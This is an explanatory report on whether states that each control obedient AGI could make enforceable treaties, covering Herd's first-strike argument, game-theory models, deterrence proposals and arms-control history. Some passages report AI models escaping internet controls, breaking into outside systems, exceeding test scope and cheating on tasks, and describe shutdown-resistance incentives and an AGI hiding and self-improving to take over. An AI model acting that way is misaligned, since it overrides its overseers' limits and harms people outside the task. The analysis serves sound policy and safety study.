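# Enforceable agreements among states that each control obedient AGI

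## What problem would an agreement between states with obedient AGI solve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If several governments each controlled an AGI that obeyed their orders, they might try to bind one another by treaty. A treaty could limit how powerful their systems become, commit them to building a system together, or restrict the orders each government may give.

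Such a treaty is meant to address a problem that would remain even if engineers learned to make AI obey. An AGI that reliably follows orders is no safer than the people giving them, and those people may have good reason to fear one another. Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes how that fear could end in disaster. Herd works on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and its risks.

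### Why developers and governments would choose obedience

An obedient AGI, also called instruction-following or intent-aligned, carries out the instructions of its controller, the person or body in charge of it. A value-aligned AGI instead acts on human values in general, whoever is giving it instructions. If told to black out another country's power grid, a value-aligned AGI might refuse because of the harm, while an obedient one would go ahead, perhaps after checking that the controller meant it. A treaty between states with obedient AGI can therefore rely only on the governments' own interests and scruples.

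*Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) gives several reasons to expect obedient AGI. Obedience is the default, since developers already train their models to follow instructions and would probably not release one that often failed to. It keeps the developers in control. It also makes mistakes easier to repair, because a developer can tell an obedient system to stop, or order it to be honest about its own faults and help fix them. The 2024 essay says more bluntly that the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. Herd would probably also choose obedience as the target for a first AGI, while objecting that nobody should be building one yet.

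States may end up controlling AGI even though companies build the leading systems today. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Herd argues that current US law already seems sufficient for the government to take control of AGI as a military and national security technology. A government would not have to build the system itself because it has a monopoly on force, as Herd notes in a shorter post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI far beyond human ability). Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes a similar point about companies that might try to rule alone: a company's own government can monitor it, and can seize it or threaten to once it grows too powerful.

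Values trained into a model would not reassure a rival state much either. One commenter on Herd's 2024 essay noted that people can easily make a value-aligned open model purely obedient, with little loss of ability. Herd agreed that the values in current models are far too weak to count on.

### Reliable obedience is an assumption

Nobody has yet shown how to build an AGI that will dependably follow orders. By 2025 Herd had come to think it more likely that developers would aim for obedience, and less likely that they would find it easy. One difficulty is that a system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist being shut down or given a new goal, since either would stop it from finishing the task. Herd suggests giving the system a ranked list of standing orders, with shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and completing the current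 task third, but admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack".

Another difficulty is that a state is made up of many people, so its AGI would have to recognize who may give it orders, detect impostors, deal with contradictory instructions from a group, and know whom to obey if the usual controller died or lost office. Herd offers no good solution to any of this. Jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model complies when it should refuse, is a further problem. Herd wrote in 2025 that every current language model was vulnerable to it, and training that puts more weight on following instructions could worsen the weakness.

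Events in 2026 gave these doubts some support. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning shot, evidence that capable AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

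In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The Decoder reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

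These conditions were unusual because the testers had removed or reduced the normal safeguards and the assigned tasks were themselves hacking exercises. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further problems and found no other case as severe as its four. According to OpenAI, a main cause was cheating. The agents were looking for solutions to the tasks they had been set, and many would not give up on tasks that seemed impossible. This kind of failure still matters for a treaty, because an AGI that behaved the same way could break one that its government sincerely meant to keep. The other parties would then have to guess whether the breach was accidental or ordered.

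### Herd's argument, step by step

Suppose, though, that obedience works. Herd's argument begins there, with AGIs that take orders.

The next step is that no controller uses the first AGI to stop everyone else from building one, a move alignment researchers call a pivotal act. Herd assumes a fairly slow takeoff, in which AI takes months or years to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. An early AGI would then have no exotic means of disabling rival hardware, so it would have to hack into competing projects, sabotage them, and keep watching the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. Herd thinks governments are more likely than companies to take the risk, but that their attempts are also more likely to escalate. A commenter cited as a precedent that the United States did not stop the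 Soviet atomic project, though doing so might have preserved its monopoly on the bomb.

So AGIs spread, including some capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up progress by doing the research that produces more capable AI. An early form of this has since appeared. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing ability to build its own successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He describes the process as beginning across the industry. Herd is describing a later stage, in which AI does this research without people.

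Finally, someone could order an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. In the scenario Herd describes, the AGI sets up factories in a remote place, underground, or if necessary far from Earth. The factories build robots and more factories, and the growing industrial base helps the AGI become more intelligent. It keeps inventing weapons and strategies until it finds one that will win without killing more people than its controller will accept. Whoever starts first probably wins, and better network security would not help much, because the preparations happen outside the networks that defenders guard.

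Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, the police offer each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, but if both talk they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Prisoners who expect to face the same choice many times can keep each other quiet, because a betrayal now invites retaliation later. Herd's version has a single round, because a successful first strike leaves nobody to retaliate. It also has many players, and their number grows as the technology spreads, while a single defector is enough to ruin things for the rest. Herd later conceded that the comparison is imperfect but kept it for the intuition it gives.

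After the discussion, Herd took the more qualified view that the world might survive for a time with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless those systems discovered ways of coordinating that no human has thought of. A simple calculation (not Herd's) shows why the number of controllers and the length of time both matter. Suppose each controller has a 1% chance per year of ordering a strike, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* controllers strikes in *t* years is then 0.99<sup>*nt*</sup>. This is about 74% for three controllers over ten years, but only about 5% for thirty controllers over ten years or three controllers over a century. The 1% is arbitrary, and real governments watch and influence one another. Still, keeping the number of controllers small can only delay a strike, so a lasting treaty must also reduce the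 yearly risk from each controller.

### Objections, and Herd's replies

One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attacker can defeat every rival and keep new ones from arising, its attack is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts cannot be as hard as Herd says. If they are that hard, the attacker cannot hold on to its victory. Herd accepted that the same capabilities serve for both attacks and pivotal acts, but argued that decent leaders will put off using them because they hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the most ruthless controller will tend to move first. This answers the contradiction, but the argument now depends more on a claim about the character of leaders than on one about technology. Another commenter thought "pivotal act" covered both taking control of the world for good and merely preventing anyone else from doing so for the foreseeable future. The second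 might be much easier.

A skeptic doubted that AGI would favor attack over defense, since everyone else would probably have AGI too and the defenders together would have far more resources than a single attacker. The skeptic also asked why exponential growth should favor the attacker when it is open to both sides. Herd replied that the worst actors will be the first to go all out, while better ones will balk at turning the landscape over to arms production. Herd also argued that releasing a great deal of energy on a target is easier than building something that can withstand a nuclear weapon, but granted that the true balance is unknown. Neither side in that thread had much evidence. One participant, who called the question a giant crux, knew of no literature on it and could point only to an old forum post and a Twitter poll with 30 votes.

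It is also unclear whether a state could hide a bid for dominance. One commenter argued that a system that improves itself through new training runs still needs either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to conceal, or its own ultra-precise manufacturing, which is extremely difficult to set up. Herd replied that the scenario concerns fully autonomous systems, which must wait for robots of roughly human ability, probably ten years away or less. The commenter expected at least two or three years in which human-level AI exists without that kind of autonomy. If so, a secret bid during those years would still need large, visible facilities that inspectors could find.

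Others doubted that the game has only one round. One reader argued that more players might mean more deterrence, because the peaceful ones all share an interest in stopping an aggressor and will always outnumber it. Herd agreed that this may be true of nuclear weapons. But the leader of a nuclear state cannot expect to survive a nuclear war unharmed, whereas the controller of a sufficiently advanced AGI might reasonably expect to survive and prosper after striking first, and to have no further need of allies. Another commenter hoped that each side's AGI would advise its controller to cooperate. Herd hoped so too, but was not sure that cooperation would be the better strategy.

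Within two days of posting, Herd conceded that the first groups to control AGI probably would try to stop the rest, even at some risk. In Herd's own hopeful scenario, a government with AGI calls for a voluntary worldwide moratorium and promises to share the benefits, then immediately sets its AGI to finding and sabotaging projects in other countries. Those countries would see this as an attack, and the expectation of it could lead to a preventive war. So stopping proliferation would not remove the danger. An agreement between states would have to offer a way to avoid both the uncontrolled spread of self-improving AGI and one state's use of force to keep it for itself.

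### The kinds of agreement on offer

Three kinds of agreement are meant to do this. A capability cap would limit how powerful any party's AI may become, usually by limiting compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Joint development would have rival governments build AGI together, in what Forethought calls an international consortium, so that none of them holds it alone. Rules on use would let each state keep its own AGI but forbid certain orders, such as telling it to attack another party or to improve itself in secret.

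Herd at first dismissed treaties. When a commenter proposed a long international pause, Herd replied that the United States and China might conceivably agree to one, but could not see them keeping to it. By March 2025, Herd was drafting a comment for the White House, hoping that the United States might work with China to slow the spread of AGI. Two months later, Herd observed that people rarely consider such an agreement, although the United States and Russia had cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons under similar incentives. Amodei also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, and singles out the difficulty of verifying compliance.

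## When would a state keep its word, and what would punish a breach?

No court or police force can force the great powers to keep a treaty, so a treaty between them lasts only while each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. That preference depends on what a state expects to gain by cheating and what the other parties could do in response.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, which is Herd's model for the race to AGI, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint but lack confidence in each other. The payoffs determine which of the two games states are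 playing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in 1978 to analyze the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety and its neighbors arm in response.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In its example, two restrained states get 10 points each and two racing states get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival. Restraint has the higher expected payoff whenever a state sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back. If these numbers are roughly right, a treaty could survive a lot of mistrust.

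### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual premises for a US race to superintelligence are reasons to fear racing. Like those who want the United States to race, they assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

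One reason for a state to keep its word is that racing could start a war. An AI that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand what was at stake, but then the racing state would have no need to race. It could try to hide the project, though energy use, construction and supply chains would probably give it away, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

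Another reason to keep an agreement is the risk of losing control. An AI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that built it. A decisive lead also requires very fast progress, because rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere, and fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the AI. The few people in command of such a system could also overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

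Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think that even very imperfect inspections could support a treaty. They doubt that the treaty would need strong enforcement, because among leaders who understood the danger "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough".

### How far the argument holds

Their own paper contains a harder case. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. A government that cares only about survival will build, since 10% is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. This is a much stricter standard than one in nine, although the example leaves out the risk that building would start a war.

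The size of the dangers therefore matters a great deal, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, also leaves that question open, but calculates how large the dangers must be for mutual restraint to be stable. In its model, the first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected prize, but it also exposes both countries to a shared cost, *c*, from accidents, misuse or war. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the extra prize is larger than *c*, and mutual restraint becomes stable if it is smaller. With *A* = 100,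 *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, chosen only for illustration, the threshold is a shared cost of 16.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates how high the chance of losing control must be before restraint becomes stable. The chance must exceed 50% if disaster would be as bad as winning is good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The post's author thinks nine times is a conservative guess. One commenter pointed out that leaders may value winning differently because superintelligence could let them personally live for a very long time.

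*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower threshold for stable restraint than the LessWrong post. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about the technology and a 15% chance that a state which wins by racing loses control. Under the paper's formulas, mutual restraint becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with about 5.7 times in the post at the same risk. At about 8.9 times, the paper's formulas imply that each state would hold back even if the other raced. Most of the difference between the paper and the post comes from how they model a pause. In the post, a state that pauses gets nothing, and one that races alone is sure to reach superintelligence. In the paper, states that pause still develop AI, slowly and safely, and each keeps an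 even chance of winning.

Agreements are harder to keep when the rivals are unequal. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for a situation in which the leading state fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the trailing state uses the pause as a chance to race. A treaty would then have to give the weaker state something more than the leader's restraint.

The most serious objection concerns the premise that governments understand what is at stake. That understanding is supposed to produce restraint, but it also makes getting ahead more attractive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. None of these models can determine which effect would be stronger, because that depends on what particular leaders believe.

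### A condition for keeping the agreement

A simple calculation brings the main quantities together. Let *W* be the value to a state of cheating successfully, *R* the value of mutual restraint, and *P* the value of cheating when the other parties catch the state and stop it. Let *d* be the chance that they stop it in time. Cheating is then worth (1 − *d*)*W* + *dP* on average. Restraint pays if *R* is at least as large, which means

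*d* ≥ (*W* − *R*) / (*W* − *P*).

With made-up values of *W* = 100, *R* = 60 and *P* = 20, the right-hand side is 40/80, so restraint is worthwhile if the others have at least an even chance of stopping a cheater in time.

Harsher punishment can make up for weaker inspection. If *P* falls from 20 to −100, the required chance of detection drops from 50% to 20%. Mistrust raises the required chance, because restraint is worth less to a state that suspects its rival of cheating. If suspicion cuts *R* from 60 to 40 while *P* stays at 20, the required chance rises from 50% to 75%.

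Even 50% is hard to reach, because the other parties must detect the breach, have the means to stop it, and be willing to use them. If each of these is 80% likely once the earlier steps have succeeded, *d* is only about 51%. A shorter breakout time (the time from the start of a violation to a decisive advantage) also lowers *d*, and secrecy has a similar effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop AI quickly or slowly, and find that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden for a while. A longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

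So far the calculation assumes that a successful cheater can control what it has built. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance it loses control, and that this outcome is worth 0 to it. The average value of unpunished cheating falls from 100 to 50, which is less than the 60 it would get from restraint. The state would then keep the agreement with no inspectors at all, provided it expected its rival to do the same. Smaller risks have smaller effects:

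| Chance that a successful cheater loses control | Average value of unpunished cheating | Chance of stopping a cheater needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 90 | 43% |
| 20% | 80 | 33% |
| 30% | 70 | 20% |
| 40% or more | 60 or less | 0% |

### Reliable obedience makes cheating safer

The more reliably an AGI follows orders, the less its controller needs to fear losing control of it, and the more attractive successful cheating becomes. As engineers make a state's AGI more reliable, the state moves from the bottom of the table toward the top. A treaty between states with dependable AGI would therefore have to rely more on detection, punishment and fear of war than a treaty between states that fear their own machines.

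This inference comes from a very simple model, and governments may not behave as it predicts. Still, the formula from Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result. If the chance of losing control falls from 15% to 5%, mutual restraint is stable only if catastrophe is about 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times. Fudenberg and Koh also find a similar pattern. In their main analysis, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. They model firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

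Their model also shows how safety research could help a treaty. When safety advances faster, restraint is easier to sustain at a given level of risk, because firms don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. Progress on obedience could therefore make a secret race less frightening, but also make it easier to wait. In the model, a race remains possible even when safety progress is very fast.

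The other dangers that *The Manhattan Trap* describes would remain even if AGI were reliably obedient. A rival has at least as much to fear from an AGI that reliably obeys a hostile government, so there would still be a risk of war. The danger of concentrated power would also remain, but it is a poor deterrent because the leader deciding whether to cheat may be the person who would gain that power.

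### What the other parties could do to a great power

The mildest punishment is to withhold the benefits of the agreement, such as access to a jointly built AI or shared research. A party that hosts such a service could cut off the cheater within hours, with little risk of escalation. But the cutoff hurts only a state that still needs the service, and a state close to a decisive advantage would soon stop needing it.

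The other parties could also punish a breach by ending their own restraint. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The threat deters cheating only if enough rounds are likely to remain before AGI arrives. Suppose that accelerating first adds 20 to a country's expected prize and that the shared risk lowers each country's payoff by 5. In each round that passes without AGI, two restrained countries get 5 each and two racing countries get 3 each, while a country that races alone gets 8. With these illustrative numbers, the threat deters both countries from cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 30%. The threat therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, which is when the parties would need it most.

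Economic sanctions could do more damage, but against a great power such as the United States or China they would have to come from a coalition of willing states, because either country could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Sanctions usually take months or years to have an effect, and the target can retaliate. In April 2025, for example, China answered new American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Sanctions might suit a slow breach, such as obstructing inspectors, but would probably come too late to stop a state that was rushing to build superintelligence.

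Cutting off chips targets the problem more directly. At a US Senate hearing in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic has also written that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in such controls, but a few firms in the United States and allied countries do dominate the supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could therefore use this punishment against China much more easily than China could use it against them.

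Cutting off a country's chip supply would also be slow to take effect, because the chips it already has would keep running. A cut-off would limit how fast a cheater could expand but do little about a project that already has enough hardware. It would also give the target a reason to build its own supply chain, which would remove the threat. And it could make Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips, an even more dangerous point of dispute.

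One way around the imbalance is to give both sides control over the chip supply. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the deal, called Plan A, is supposed to work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can. The two countries would jointly control new chips and put all chips in data centers that both can audit. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running, so either could switch off much of the other's computing almost at once.

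### Sabotage and force

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that states would resort to sabotage with or without a treaty. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to wreck the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. A great power with good hackers or spies could act alone, and quickly if it had arranged access beforehand. The cheater might not know at first who was responsible. That could keep the conflict small, or it could lead the cheater to retaliate against the wrong country.

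MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but its threat is different. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM relies mainly on preventive sabotage, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy has attacked, but under MAIM a state must judge how close its rival is to superintelligence and act before the rival gets there. If it misjudges, it may let a real bid succeed or attack a project that was within the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

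Open force is the last resort. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty, drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which the possible measures against violators include destroying infrastructure. Missiles can reach a known data center in minutes or hours. But a strike on a nuclear-armed state risks nuclear war, and the few precedents offer little reassurance. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Katzke and Futerman warn that the option of using conventional weapons and cyberattacks could make a preventive strike more likely, because the attacker might expect the war to stay limited.

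Even a successful strike mostly delays the cheater. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, a 2026 modeling study, uses forecasts of each country's compute and of software progress to model how long strikes could keep a country from training a model of a given size. The cheater would also keep whatever it had copied elsewhere, including the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### Would the victim really do it?

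Plan A relies on such a threat. Nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China's would be in Canada, within reach of the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centers. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" and doubts that a government would carry out the threat.

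If the United States cheats and China finds out, China can destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or leave them standing and join the race. Destroying them would cause certain, immediate and enormous economic damage, and it would not improve China's chances of winning. Under Plan A's figures for 2040, China would have 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%. If both lost their data centers and had to rely on chips kept in storage, China would have 8% and the United States 80%. The Americans might also have copied their weights and research before the attack.

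To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought concludes that the threat is believable only while both governments still believe that a very fast race would risk an AI takeover, a fear that reliable obedience would weaken. A government that hesitated for a few days might act too late. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could avoid this delay by carrying out the strikes without human approval, though a false alarm would then be disastrous.

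These problems mostly concern *d* in the calculation above. A potential cheater will heavily discount even a severe punishment if carrying it out would also ruin the victim.

### States outside the agreement

A state that never signed the agreement can't breach it, but its AGI project could be as dangerous to the parties as a member's breach. If the project relies on imported chips, the parties could probably stop it fairly easily. With the United States and China on the same side, two of the five Security Council vetoes would no longer block sanctions, and the main chip suppliers could act together. The parties could also offer the state benefits for joining, such as access to shared AI systems. This is safer than threatening it, and they could withdraw the benefits if it later broke the agreement.

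An outsider with nuclear weapons or its own chip industry would be hard to punish for most of the same reasons as a great power. If the parties cannot stop such a state, each gains less from restraint, because restraint no longer prevents the outcome they feared. Their agreement could then collapse even if neither had cheated.

Bringing in a third power does not fully solve this. Forethought considers what would happen to Plan A if Europe caught up with the leaders. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centers and China only the rest, neither could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it couldn't reach itself, and could do little if China and Europe broke the agreement together.

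## What have rival states agreed before, on weapons and on AI?

Great powers have limited their weapons by treaty, but only rarely. The calculations in the last section included only the benefits of a better chance of detection. But detection usually requires inspectors, and a state takes a risk by letting them in.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two rivals that spend heavily on weapons rarely agree to spend less, when they could often do so and keep the same balance of power. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

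Arms inspections can reveal too much. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal must be transparent enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side an advantage that tempts it to break the deal and attack. Sometimes no amount of inspection satisfies both requirements.

They set this out in a formal model in which one state might arm and another watches it. Suppose first that there are no inspectors and the watching state relies on spies and satellites. Leaving aside the lower weight that states give to the future, a deal can hold only if

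[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

*λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by having a deal, *G* is what the cheater gains from being armed instead of punished, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

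With made-up values of *S* = 20, *λ* = 0.2 and *k* = 2, the watching state needs a 37.5% chance of catching an unfinished attempt if the prize *G* is 60, and an 87.5% chance if it is 100. Above 110, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because a cheater would accept a one-in-five chance of succeeding before anyone could respond. A decisive advantage from AGI would be a very large prize, so a treaty on AGI might need to make cheating slow as well as visible.

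Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but in the model they may also worsen the inspected state's prospects in a war, and deals fail when they do. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three settings, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had little left to hide, but its obstruction kept inspectors from reassuring anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from a distance, and accepted inspections only where they would expose little else.

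Other scholars emphasize domestic politics more, especially hawks who block treaties. Coe and Vaynman reply that these hawks have a strong case only because each government refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks.

### Why AGI would be especially hard to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this account in 2023 by asking which technologies make the problem worse. They look at how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and at how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is everywhere, they will see more secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found roughly this pattern:

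| | Few uses | Uses throughout the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for limits | Warships and aircraft: limits possible with little inspection |
| **Military version hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

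They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Still, AGI seems to belong in the bottom right corner. Turning a merchant ship into a warship takes a shipyard and a lot of time, but an obedient AGI could switch from repairing a hospital's software to looking for weaknesses in a foreign power grid on the same day, with only a new order.

An inspector who watched the system closely enough to tell the difference might also see military plans and trade secrets. Worse, the inspector might copy the weights and so take the capability that the treaty was meant to limit. Even a tour of a data center would show a rival how to sabotage it, which would help the rival as much with a surprise attack as with punishing a breach.

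States could escape the bottom right corner by limiting something narrower than AGI itself. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the large stock of specialized chips needed to train a leading model.

### Battleships that everyone could count

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that states can limit major weapons without inspectors. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties also stopped building capital ships for ten years, and they scrapped dozens that were already afloat or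 partly built.

The parties had to report the dimensions of new ships, and otherwise relied on naval attachés and spies to monitor each other. Coe and Vaynman call these naval limits the most successful arms control of the period, and think they worked because espionage could reliably reveal the construction of capital ships. Broader limits on arms failed. Britain resisted the inspections they would have required, fearing that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker.

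Competition soon moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A 1930 treaty closed that gap for the three largest navies. Japan and Italy also built cruisers heavier than the rules allowed. The only penalty was the risk that others would start building too. At the end of 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit. Japan hid the work so well that the US Navy was still underestimating the ship's guns during the war.

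This history supports limiting things that are large and slow to build, such as the biggest data centers. It also suggests that states will put their effort into whatever the treaty leaves out. But AI can advance faster than a navy could, and counting hardware reveals less about its strength. A battleship took about four years to build, which gave rivals time to respond, and its tonnage was a fair guide to its strength. Better algorithms can make an AI system far more capable on the same chips, without any visible change for spies to detect.

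### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that peaceful purposes do not justify, rather than all dangerous germs, because medical researchers need them. Whether a sample is legal can therefore depend on what its owner intends to do with it.

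The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a weapons program but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

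Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The lack of inspections may therefore have done harm in two ways, by letting the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons and by leaving its officials no way to learn that the Americans had given theirs up. In 2001 the United States nevertheless rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defense and business secrets at risk.

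Of the four cases, this one should worry supporters of an AI treaty most. The agreement restricted purpose, as a promise about how a state will use its AGI would, and the Soviet Union hid a forbidden program behind civilian laboratories for nearly two decades. AI looks easier to control in one way, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas growing dangerous germs takes only a few rooms and ordinary equipment. But the stakes are higher, because a secret AGI project might give a state a decisive advantage over a country with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet program did not.

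### Inspectors at the factory gate

Hostile great powers can inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

Each side first declared where its missiles were, and inspectors from the other side checked the declaration and watched the missiles being destroyed. In the first three years, each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at declared sites. Inspectors lived beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah, and checked what came out of the gate. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked very much like a stage of a banned missile. The American inspectors could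 therefore X-ray large containers to identify the missile inside without having access to the whole factory.

A complete ban made violations easier to prove, because inspectors enforcing a limit of 500 missiles must count them all, while under a ban a single missile proves a violation. The trade-off was also fairly mild, because both sides were destroying the weapons they showed inspectors, and these weapons had no civilian use.

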